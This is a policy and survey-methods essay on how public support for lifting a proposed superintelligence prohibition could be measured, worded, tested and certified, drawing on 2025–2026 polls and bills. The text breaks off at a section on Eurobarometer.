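# Measuring and certifying public support for superintelligence

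## The public-support condition and what it leaves undefined

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, with the prohibition "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and before there is "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means artificial intelligence (AI) that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies aim to build it in the coming decade, according to a note published with the statement.

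The statement's public-support condition, "strong public buy-in", means that nobody may build superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it. To apply the condition, someone has to ask the public, count the answers, compare the count with an agreed level, and declare a result that can withstand challenges from people who dislike it. The statement doesn't provide a procedure for any of these steps.

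More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; the institute's website now dates the text to March 2026), lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The list is evidence that the worry crosses party lines, but it does not measure public opinion because signatories choose themselves.

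### Two conditions joined by "and"

The scientific condition requires broad agreement among researchers that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. The public-support condition concerns consent, so a perfectly safe system could still fail it. Both must be met before a government lifts the prohibition. However, the phrase "not lifted before" does not require a government to lift the prohibition once both are met, so keeping it for years afterward would not contradict the text.

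Signatories differ over how much public support matters. In the release, the AI researcher Stuart Russell describes the statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which leaves out public consent. Bengio wants the public to have "a much stronger say", which is less than a veto. The actor Stephen Fry sees "simply no need" to pursue superintelligence, and a poll seems unlikely to change the mind of someone who holds that view.

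The two conditions also depend on each other. In a national US poll that the institute published alongside the statement, 64% said superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. These people make their support conditional on that agreement, so their answer before it doesn't reliably predict their answer after it. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reported the 64% as agreement with the whole statement, although Hardin's description of the result covers only the scientific condition.

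### What the wording leaves open

Neither the statement, with its paragraph of context, nor the institute's release defines "strong public buy-in" or specifies what the public would have to support. "Buy-in" could mean support for building superintelligence some day, for lifting the prohibition this year, or for trusting a particular company with the work. A person could favour the first and still oppose either of the others.

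The definition of superintelligence also varies. The statement's context describes systems that beat all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the Hardin release uses "most", so a system that outperformed everyone on two thirds of such tasks would qualify only under the release. The term has since become more ambiguous in American politics. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that US government documents would from then on use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A respondent who has picked up that usage may think a question about superintelligence is about chatbots.

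The condition also doesn't define whose support counts. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained in the release that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable, and added, "We did". The institute had polled Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity. One signatory writes in the essay *The perpetual technological cage* that he or she signed because superintelligence without a global consensus would expose everyone to the risks and benefit only a few. If the condition requires worldwide support, a favourable American poll does little to show that it has been met. Someone would also have to decide whether to pool all respondents, which would give India and China together more than a third of the weight, or to require support in each country separately.

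"Strong" also has at least two meanings. It can describe how many people are in favour or how firmly they hold that view. If a survey found that 62% supported building superintelligence and only 15% supported it strongly, the result might satisfy someone who asks for a large majority but not someone who asks for firm conviction.

The text does not specify who judges whether either condition has been met, how often to assess them, or how long an assessment remains valid. Its wording suggests that the conditions need to be met only once. If public support collapsed a year after the prohibition ended, nothing in the text would reinstate the prohibition.

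The closest thing to a rule is the institute's own use of polling. The release cites the poll as evidence that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in. The organisers therefore accept a national survey as proof that the condition has not been met, but they have not said what survey would prove that it has.

### Why the default matters

Under the statement, the prohibition stands until somebody shows public support. A survey with a clear majority in favour could help to end it. The prohibition would stay in force if a survey found a clear majority against, asked a muddled question or was distrusted by half the country, or if there were no survey at all. If companies could instead build superintelligence until the public showed that it objected, the same muddled survey would leave them free to continue. That is close to the actual position in the United States, where the prohibition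 remains a proposal and Congress has done little to restrain the industry.

The public-support condition gives the two sides unequal reasons to care about good measurement. People who want the prohibition to last lose nothing if nobody designs the survey, because the prohibition stays in place without a positive result. Developers need a positive result, so they have a motive to commission polls until they get one. Without a fixed standard, they can cite the most favorable poll as proof, and supporters of the ban can dismiss every favorable poll as inadequate.

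Wrongly finding public support could also do more harm than missing it. A survey that misses real support delays the technology until the next survey, while one that finds support where none exists could clear the way for a system that, if the signatories' fears are right, nobody could control or recall. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on those who want to build. But delay could also hold back benefits. The statement's context says that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", and some of those gains might come only from more capable systems. There is also a democratic objection that if public support is never measured, the conditional prohibition becomes a permanent one that the public never chose.

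### A permanent ban by comparison

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have openly proposed a permanent ban on developing superintelligence. They announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. In the sponsors' release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders says the act would "permanently ban" such development. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders's office, gives no end date for the ban and mentions no way of lifting it. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

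The same summary describes a temporary pause on other advanced AI development, lasting until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models. Neither measure depends on public opinion. If Americans came to favour superintelligence, they could use the ordinary remedy of electing a Congress to repeal the law.

The bill also covers a wider class of systems than the statement. Its summary defines superintelligence to include any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban could therefore cover a system that is only about as capable as people in many fields, which is not superintelligence in the statement's sense. A poll that used the bill's definition would not measure support for superintelligence as the statement uses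 the term.

An earlier Sanders bill shows that legislators can write a conditional restraint that specifies how it ends. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. An Effective Altruism Forum post on the bill notes that its text cites the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes the bill as keeping the moratorium in place until Congress passes AI safety legislation and "such legislation expressly terminates the moratorium". The clause specifies who decides (Congress) and how (by a statute that expressly ends the moratorium), while the public-support condition specifies neither.

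Neither bill is close to becoming law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the superintelligence ban "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. Republicans then lost both chambers in the November midterms (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026), and Sanders and Casar had urged Democrats to make the ban a priority if that happened. A president who opposes the ban can still veto it.

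### Who would give the public a say

Trump objects to restraint itself. He told the General Assembly that the United States would "encourage" superintelligence and "not rein it in". He softened somewhat after the midterms. The Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails': Trump warns US must win AI race* describes him as willing to work with Democrats on safeguards but opposed to any rule that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. A domestic survey does not answer that argument, because if China would build superintelligence anyway, as Trump believes, American reluctance would only affect which country builds it first.

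Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that the public should have a role in decisions about AI, while his company continues to build it. When Anderson Cooper asked him on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." Fortune (2025) reported the exchange and his remark that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making such decisions. He concluded that governments should regulate AI more. A year later, he wrote in a post, summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Rejects AI Governance for Human Control*, that AI must remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that choices about automation belong to society, governments, companies and individuals together.

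Critics reply that this comes too late. A legitimate democratic process "would start with deciding whether to build it in the first place", according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, which dismisses consultations on how AI models should behave as little more than market research. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a stronger measure, a council of 100 randomly selected citizens whose choices would bind federal contractors, but its members too would choose how models behave and not whether companies build them. Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, returned to Amodei's "no one" in a column against putting AI to a vote at all. The public-support condition follows the order the critics want, with the public deciding whether to build superintelligence before anyone builds it.

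### From a question to a declaration

Suppose that a government had adopted the prohibition and that a polling firm asked 1,000 American adults whether they supported building superintelligence. The support question is the survey question whose result would decide whether the public-support condition was met. If the firm drew the 1,000 adults from a list of all home addresses so that every adult had a known, non-zero chance of selection, they would be a probability sample. If it instead invited people who had signed up to answer surveys, usually online and for pay, they would come from an opt-in panel, and nobody could work out any given adult's chance of taking part.

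Suppose 60% of a simple random sample of 1,000 people answer yes. The margin of error is the range around that figure that reflects chance in drawing the sample. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 3 percentage points, so the range runs from 57% to 63%. The formula covers only chance. If the question were slanted, or if certain kinds of people refused to answer, the result could move by ten points while the margin of error stayed at about 3. Survey researchers use the term "total survey error" for all the ways a result can miss the true value.

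A tracking poll repeats the same question at intervals, and each repetition is called a wave. A standing survey has lasting funding and staff and repeats its questions for years or decades. Neither can settle whether the condition is met without a threshold, the level of support required. If the threshold were 60%, the imaginary result above would equal it exactly, and true support could easily be lower. A certifier, meaning a person or body with the authority to decide, would then have to declare whether the public had met the threshold.

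Before such a declaration can be made, someone has to write the support question and test it against other wordings. The question then has to be asked in a survey, either a standing one with a long record or a tracking poll that can move faster. The survey needs a sample of real people, not software answering in their place, and outsiders must be able to estimate the sample's errors. Before anyone collects data, the organisers have to pre-register the survey by publishing the question, sample, analysis and decision rule with a date. Analysts can then compare the result with the threshold and repeat the survey after a set interval. The certifier declares whether the condition is met, and can draw on earlier cases in which public support had to be shown before a decision went ahead.

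## How the question is worded and tested

Five American polls in September 2026 asked about halting or slowing AI, and their results are hard to reconcile at first sight. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found 68% of likely voters in favour of the bill that Sanders and Casar had announced the week before, as Common Dreams reported. A few days later the London firm Public First, working for Politico, found 48% of adults in favour of a pause, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Americans wanted to slow development "but not stop it", according to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% wanted companies to stop. Four days before the midterms, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that Bryson Gillette,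 a public affairs firm, had found 58% of voters against companies building superintelligent AI at all.

Two polls from other months can be compared with them. One is the survey behind the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute summarised in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The other is by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, and *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) published the poll's main results in November. In the table, quotation marks enclose wording as published, and everything else is paraphrased.

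| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question and answers offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams | Published 9 September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First for Politico, reported by Blaze Media | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | Pause AI development or continue it, with "don't know" recorded | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
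| YouGov for CBS News | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Preferred pace of AI development, with slowing down and stopping completely among the answers | Most for slowing down, very few for stopping completely |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | What AI companies should do, with four options, among them slowing down and "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" | 47% slow down, 30% stop, 23% another answer or none |
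| Bryson Gillette, reported by Mousicos | End of September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | View of companies building superintelligent AI, meaning AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | 29 September – 5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults, online | How developers should proceed with superhuman AI, with answers from never to "as quickly as possible" | 64% never or only once proven safe and controllable, 5% as quickly as possible |
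| Blue Rose Research, reported by Teslo | Published November 2026 | Just over 2,000 adults | Several questions, including one on living in a world run by superintelligent AI and one on whether superintelligent agents should exist | 59% reject such a world, 45% want no such agents |

News coverage often gives the percentages without the full question. A certification needs the exact wording, because a few words can change what a percentage means.

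### What changes with the wording

Data for Progress asked about the bill's temporary pause and its permanent ban in a single question, a format survey researchers call double-barrelled. A voter who liked the pause but disliked the ban had to give one answer to both, so the 68% doesn't show how many people support either measure alone.

The bill's definition also changed after the poll. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders first used the "match or exceed" standard, but by 23 September the sponsors had narrowed it to AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", as Common Dreams reported. A system that only matches people in most domains would meet the first definition but not the second. It is not known which definition, if either, the 68% had in mind.

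Public First offered a more abstract choice. Respondents could say that AI is already advanced enough and further development needs a pause, or that work on more powerful models should continue because of its benefits. The bill, by contrast, provides for a regulator and would end the pause once that regulator is in place. People may well be more willing to accept a pause when they know how it would end.

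The number of answer options also affects the result. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that in December 2025 about 8 in 10 registered voters favoured careful development to manage risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. For anyone who wanted no development at all, the closest option was "careful". Quinnipiac's four options separated the 30% who would stop from those who would slow down. Together the two groups make up 77%, close to the Fox News figure, and a campaigner could cite either 30% or 77% as support for restraint. Public First offered a pause but no slowdown, and 48% chose the pause. If that includes the 30% who would stop, the other 18 points presumably came from people who would have picked a slowdown, though this can't be checked because the two firms questioned different samples.

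The word "stop" is ambiguous. In Quinnipiac's version, 30% chose an option in which companies would stop until someone could evaluate the safety of their systems, which amounts to a pause. Very few CBS News respondents chose to stop AI development completely.

Measured support also depends on whether analysts count people with no opinion. In the Politico poll 22% didn't know, while in the Data for Progress poll about 7% chose neither side. If analysts exclude these people, support for a pause in the Politico poll rises from 48% to 48/(48 + 31), or 61%, and support for the bill in the Data for Progress poll rises from 68% to 73%. The gap between the two polls shrinks from 20 points to 12. If a question about support for superintelligence produced the Politico figures and the threshold were 60%, support would reach the threshold only if people with no opinion were excluded.

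A definition can change answers by more than that. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults in April 2023, and 48% expected AI to do more good than harm. Two or three months earlier, Monmouth University had found 9%. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have brought hostile machines to mind. It also gave people fewer answer options between good and harm, so the definition alone can't explain the gap.

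The 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute gave respondents a long description of superhuman AI, which Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces. It said that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the statement's own definition. It also said that such systems could outmanoeuvre human organisations and improve themselves, that many researchers think they could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, and that proponents promise enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. Respondents also rated lists of benefits and risks, including curing disease and human extinction. The report presents these ratings before respondents' overall positions. If the survey used the same order, respondents had just spent several minutes thinking about possibilities such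 as extinction when they gave their overall position.

Some organisations deliberately brief respondents. In its questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) tells people that some experts fear AI could escape human control and cause massive harm, while others consider this an overreaction. This estimates what the public would think after hearing both sides, not what it thinks now. The informed opinion may be a better guide to policy, but a certifier would have to decide beforehand which of the two counts as buy-in.

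The alternative offered may affect the result more than any other choice in wording the question. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. When the options were a ban on more powerful systems and mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. When they were a temporary ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. The institute calls the ban "outright" in one summary and "temporary" in the other, which could explain some of the difference in support but is unlikely to explain all 42 points. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most voters prefer measures for safe deployment to either extreme. A pollster who asked these voters only the second question would have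 reported a large majority for a ban.

### What else differs between the polls

Polls differ in whom they question as well as in wording. Data for Progress questioned likely voters, while Public First questioned all adults. In one September 2025 survey, Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% of adults and 66% of registered voters said AI could be used in dangerous ways within a few years. Both groups answered the same question in the same week, so the population alone made a difference of 3 points. The choice between voters and adults would produce a 20-point difference only on an unusual question. How each firm sampled its respondents could add to the difference.

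The timing of the polls probably explains little of the gap either. Between the two polls, Amodei publicly supported slower AI development, after several current and former Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone. If this news had any effect, it should have raised support for a pause, but the later poll found less support.

Comparisons over longer periods are harder still. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute commissioned a YouGov poll in which 63% of voters said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. The Future of Life Institute found 64% in 2025 and Bryson Gillette found 58% in 2026. Read as a series, these numbers would show stable opposition with a small recent decline. They aren't a series. One question was about the aim of regulation, another about the conditions for development, and another about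 companies, and the 2025 figure is for adults while the 2026 figure is for registered voters. (Pollsters who repeat their own questions produce better evidence of change.)

Rethink Priorities ran into the same difficulty when it tried to check a YouGov result from spring 2023. YouGov had found 58% to 61% support for a pause on some AI research, depending on the version of the question. One version included the statement that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter for a pause. Rethink Priorities changed this to "some" leaders, to put less pressure on respondents to agree, and added a short statement of the opposing view. It found 51% in support, 25% opposed and 20% neutral.

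The fairer wording may not explain the drop of 7 to 10 points, although Rethink Priorities cautiously suggests that it does. One of YouGov's versions also contained an opposing statement, and support there was 60%. Rethink Priorities had also recruited its respondents on a different platform. Results can differ widely between pollsters even when the wording is nearly the same. When Rethink Priorities asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, 70% were in favour, compared with 55% when Monmouth asked almost the same question.

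For most pairs of polls in the table, then, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from wording, sample or date. Asking the same respondents two questions holds the sample and date constant. In the Blue Rose Research survey, 59% rejected a world run by superintelligent AI and 45% wanted no superintelligent agents to exist, a 14-point gap that sample and date can't explain. Some people apparently object to being governed by such systems but not to their existence. Two honest analysts could therefore predict different levels of "public support for superintelligence" from these answers.

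### Opposition to a ban is not support for building

Hardly any of these polls measured support for building superintelligence. Public First, CBS News, Quinnipiac, Fox News and the AP-NORC Center asked about the pace of AI development instead. The AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Answers about pace don't show whether people want superintelligence, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still look forward to superintelligence in 2050, and someone content with today's chatbots and how fast they improve may not want anyone to go beyond chatbots.

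The remaining polls measured opposition, and people who don't oppose something don't necessarily support it. In the poll where 58% were against companies building superintelligent AI, the other 42% included everyone without a view. The 25% who opposed the Sanders and Casar bill might dislike a permanent ban, a new federal agency, or Senator Sanders without supporting superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute's survey comes closest, because Bryson Gillette sorted respondents by whether they were "bought in" to development under current conditions. Respondents counted as bought in if they said development should go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. For superhuman AI, 16% were bought in, 16% were "ambiguous", and 64% were "not bought in".

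The 64% combines the 30% who said developers should never build superhuman AI with about 34% whose answer depended on safety, so only about half of this group is waiting for scientists to agree. If the scientific condition were met, some of the 34% might become supporters. Adding all of them to the 16% already bought in would give 50%, and adding the ambiguous group as well would give 66%. The survey is therefore consistent with anything from 16% to 66% support, depending on whether respondents are asked to assume that the safety problem has been solved. The label "bought in" also needs care, because the report gives inconsistent figures for it. For expert-level AI, meaning AI about as good as human specialists, Bryson Gillette's executive summary puts the share of adults bought in at just under one in ten, but a later table puts it at 17%.

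A support question has to ask about building, and it can do so in several ways. The simplest asks about the goal:

*Do you support or oppose building AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks?*

A large majority in favour would certify only that people like the idea, not that they want it soon or would accept today's companies as the builders. Respondents would also bring their own assumptions about safety, so some would mean "yes, if it's safe" and others "yes, whatever the risk". Including a time limit in the question might help. When YouGov asked about human extinction from AI with no date attached, 44% called it very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities asked about the next ten years, and only 9% thought it at least moderately likely. The response scales differed, but people given no date can imagine any date they like.

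A question about the law would stay closer to the statement's demand that the prohibition not be lifted early:

*The law now prohibits building AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Should the law keep this prohibition or end it?*

Asking whether to end a prohibition on superintelligence would certify consent to a particular decision at a particular time, which is what a legislature needs to know. But people can want to end a prohibition on something they would never support, as many people do with drugs. The choice of verb also affects the answers. In an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said that the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, while only 46% of a comparable sample said that it should forbid them, although the two have the same legal effect. Supporters of superintelligence would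 therefore prefer a question that asks whether to "forbid" it, and opponents would prefer "allow".

The question could also state that the scientific condition has been met:

*Most scientists who study AI now agree that developers can build such AI safely and keep it under control. Knowing this, do you support or oppose building it in the next few years?*

A majority on this wording would certify support given safety, and of these wordings, only this one would settle what the 34% think. It can't be used honestly until the scientists agree. If it were asked earlier, as a hypothetical, it would certify how people expect to feel in a world they haven't seen. It also gives people a persuasive fact before they choose, and a critic could fairly ask why it mentions the scientists and not the jobs.

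The best design is probably to wait until the scientific condition is met and then ask two questions, one on whether to end the prohibition and one on whether people support building. The certifier would require a sufficient result on each, which makes the test harder to pass and fits a rule that puts the burden of proof on developers. Respondents would read one sentence about the scientific finding before both questions, except for a randomly chosen group, so that analysts could measure how much the sentence affected the answers.

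The answer options need to include degrees of support, since "strong" support may refer to conviction. The polling firm Verasight asked in summer 2025 about a temporary pause on "systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place". Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* gives 67% in favour, with 36% of all respondents strongly in favour. The question began by saying that some experts had proposed the idea. A support question should leave out such endorsements, as well as lists of dangers. The preamble in the AI Policy Institute's questionnaire (2026), for example, mentions cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks before the question about government testing of AI models. These examples explain what the tests are for, but they also make it harder to object.

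### Cognitive interviews and the British referendum

Survey designers usually begin testing with cognitive interviews. An interviewer asks each of perhaps 20 or 30 people of varied age and education to answer the draft question and explain how they reached their answer. Participants may think aloud as they answer, put the question into their own words, or explain what they took a particular term to mean. The sample is far too small to estimate public opinion, but the interviews can reveal misunderstandings that survey percentages would not show, because people who misunderstand a question still choose an answer.

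Rethink Priorities noticed a question in YouGov's poll that respondents may have interpreted in different ways. The poll asked how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and their answers could have reflected how probable they thought it was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. Rethink Priorities also worried about pseudo-opinions, which are answers people make up on the spot about something they have never considered. Interviews can reveal these, because people who have just made up an answer tend to struggle to give a reason for it. With superintelligence, an interviewer would want to know whether respondents take "outperform all humans" to mean beating each person individually or all of humanity working together, whether they think "building" includes research, and whether they believe such AI already exists.

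Britain tested the question for its 2016 referendum on European Union membership in this way. The Electoral Commission, an independent body that oversees elections, has to assess whether the wording of referendum questions is intelligible. In 2015 the government proposed to ask, "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers Yes and No. The commission tested this in interviews and group discussions with members of the public, and took advice from campaigners and experts in plain language. People understood the question, but it was unbalanced because it mentioned only remaining and gave the status quo the answer "Yes". The commission recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing Yes and No with "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union". Parliament adopted the changes.

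It is impossible to know whether the change affected the outcome, but it did deprive the losing side of one complaint. If Remain had won narrowly on the original wording, Leave campaigners would have blamed the question for years, and they could have quoted the commission's own research. The support question is open to the same objection if it asks only "Do you support building superintelligence?" and offers Yes and No.

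In 2013, the commission had tested an earlier draft that asked whether the United Kingdom should "be" a member of the European Union. Some participants did not know that it already was one. A question about ending a prohibition on superintelligence likewise depends on people knowing, or believing when told, that a prohibition exists.

### Split-ballot experiments and translation

Interviews can suggest that two wordings will produce different answers, but measuring the difference requires a split-ballot experiment, in which researchers randomly assign each respondent one of the wordings. Because the two groups differ only by chance, any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. Comparisons between September's polls could not isolate the effect of wording in this way.

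The best-known example of a wording effect comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. It asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. Since the mid-1980s, it has randomly assigned some respondents to be asked about "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor". In the early years of the experiment, roughly a quarter of the first group said the country spent too little, compared with more than six in ten of the second. The gap was about 40 points, and it persisted in later years.

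Neither wording is wrong. "Welfare" makes people think of particular programmes and stereotypes of the people on them, while "assistance to the poor" makes them think of the poor themselves. The experiment can't determine which phrase better captures what Americans think about public spending. It does show that a politician who cites the result from one wording as the will of the people is choosing the answer by choosing the wording. If support for "superintelligence" and support for a plain description of it differed by even half as much, a certifier would have to justify the choice of wording before the result could mean anything.

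Pollsters routinely run small experiments of this kind. In a poll on the direction of the country, AP-NORC (2025) reversed the order of the answer options for half the sample. Some people favour whichever option they see first or hear last, and reversing the order for half the sample cancels out this effect in the total. The support question should have the same safeguard, which adds nothing to the cost of the poll.

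Testing whole wordings against each other requires many people. If two groups of size *n*₁ and *n*₂ give support of *p*₁ and *p*₂, the 95% margin on the difference is 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂). With 1,000 people in each group and support near 50%, the margin is about 4.4 points. A wording effect of 4 points, which could easily decide whether support reaches a threshold, could thus go unnoticed in a survey of 2,000 people. To detect a true difference of 5 points four times out of five, the organisers would need about 1,570 people per version, and for 3 points about 4,360. A small experiment that finds "no significant difference" therefore proves little, and the organisers should say in advance how large a difference they would tolerate.

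Translation raises the same problem between languages. A US survey needs at least a Spanish version, and a worldwide one would need dozens. The older check is back-translation, in which a second translator translates the foreign version back into English and someone compares it with the original. This catches blunders but misses phrases that are accurate but slightly warmer or colder in tone than the English, so large international surveys now tend to have several translators work independently, settle their differences in a meeting with survey specialists, and then test the result on native speakers. A Spanish translator of the support question would have to choose between *apoyar*, which can suggest active backing, and *estar a favor de*, which is closer to being in favour. Researchers can also check a translation by randomly assigning bilingual respondents to one of the two languages and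 seeing whether the answers differ.

Public First asked its pause question in six countries in September 2026, and between 45% and 51% of respondents chose the pause in each. The similar results could reflect a shared mood, or translation could have hidden some real differences and created false ones. If each country had to meet the public-support condition separately, a shift of two or three points in one country, caused by the translation of a single verb, might delay superintelligence worldwide.

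### When the key word changes its meaning

A survey question can pass every test and later become unreliable because its words change meaning. Trump's direction to government departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" is an unusually abrupt example of such a change. He told the General Assembly that "artificial" made intelligence "sound fake", and that "super" was much more accurate. Common Dreams inferred from his remarks that he did not know "super intelligence" already had a specific meaning in AI research.

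If the new usage spreads, many respondents will answer questions about superintelligence with ordinary AI in mind. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or something from science fiction. Many people like their chatbots, or at least tolerate them, so the confusion would probably raise measured support. A survey could then find public support for superintelligence that is largely support for chatbots, and overstating support is a more dangerous error than understating it. The effect would probably be larger among Trump's admirers, who have more reason than his opponents to adopt his vocabulary.

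A federal agency's questionnaire would presumably be a government document, so the agency would have to follow the president's direction and use "super intelligence" for AI in general. It would then have no official term for the systems that the statement is about.

The obvious remedy is to describe the technology without naming it, as all three candidate questions above do. Bryson Gillette's 2026 survey gave respondents some of this protection by including a definition, but its question still used the word, and the survey ran in the same weeks as Trump's speech. Descriptions also become outdated, though more slowly. "AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks" sounded like fiction a few years ago, and in a few years some people may believe they have it on their phones. To check for this, the organisers could ask after the support question, *As far as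 you know, does AI like this exist today?* If the share who say yes rises from one survey to the next while scientists still say no, the description is losing its meaning. An open question like Pew's, repeated every year, would show what new meaning is replacing it.

### Keeping a wording or repairing it

Once people start to understand a survey question differently, pollsters have trouble comparing new results with old ones. If they keep the wording, people are in effect answering a different question than before, but if they change it, they can no longer tell whether a shift in the results comes from a change in opinion or from the new wording.

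Pew used to introduce a question on how much people had heard about AI by explaining that AI learns tasks humans typically do, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". Under that wording, the share who had heard a lot rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in the summer of 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Because the wording was the same both times, readers can take the rise as a real change. By 2026 speech and pictures were an odd summary of AI, so Pew changed the question and recorded the old wording in a footnote. Readers can see from the footnote that the wording changed, but not how many percentage points the change added or removed.

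Bridging lets analysts compare survey results from before and after a change in wording. In one wave, the organisers give the old wording to one random group and the new wording to another. If 57% support building superintelligence under the old wording and 51% under the new, the new wording gives a result 6 points lower. If support is 56% under the new wording a year later, analysts add 6 points to estimate 62% under the old wording.

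The estimate is less certain than a single reading because it combines the errors of three samples. With 1,000 people in each sample, the margin of error is about 5.4 points instead of about 3, so true support on the old scale could be between roughly 57% and 67%. If the bridging wave had 4,000 people per version, the margin would fall to about 3.8 points. One large bridging wave is worth the money because every later comparison with the old series relies on it.

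Bridging also assumes that the 6-point difference stays constant. That is reasonable when the rewording fixes clumsy grammar, but not when a word is changing its meaning. The gap between answers to a question that says "superintelligence" and one that describes it should widen as more people pick up the new usage, and may widen faster among Republicans than among Democrats. The organisers should then run both versions for several waves and publish the gap for each party. The General Social Survey has in effect done this with "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" for four decades, so its users can follow the gap over time.

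The organisers should repair a defective support question even if that breaks the series. Most surveys should favour comparability when in doubt, because their value lies in the trend, but a certification compares a level of support with a threshold, and a long series of answers to a misunderstood question doesn't help with that. The organisers should look for defects early, while no decision depends on a reading, because after the first binding result each side would know which repair suited it. A protocol fixed in advance could limit this problem by specifying what evidence justifies a change, who approves it, and whether the threshold moves with the wording. In the example above, a threshold of 60% chosen with the old question in mind corresponds to 54% under the new one, so leaving it at 60% would in effect raise it by 6 points.

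## Eurobarometer and the General Social Survey as carriers of the question

The organisers of a certification could set up their own survey or add the support question to an existing one. Two existing surveys they could use are Eurobarometer, which has covered the member countries of what is now the European Union (EU) since 1973, and the General Social Survey (GSS), which has covered American adults since 1972. Both had staff, funding and published methods long before anyone argued about banning superintelligence, so neither companies nor campaigners could have designed them to win that argument. But their sponsors wanted to follow slow changes in society, whereas a certification needs an answer to one question at a particular time.

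### How a question gets into Eurobarometer

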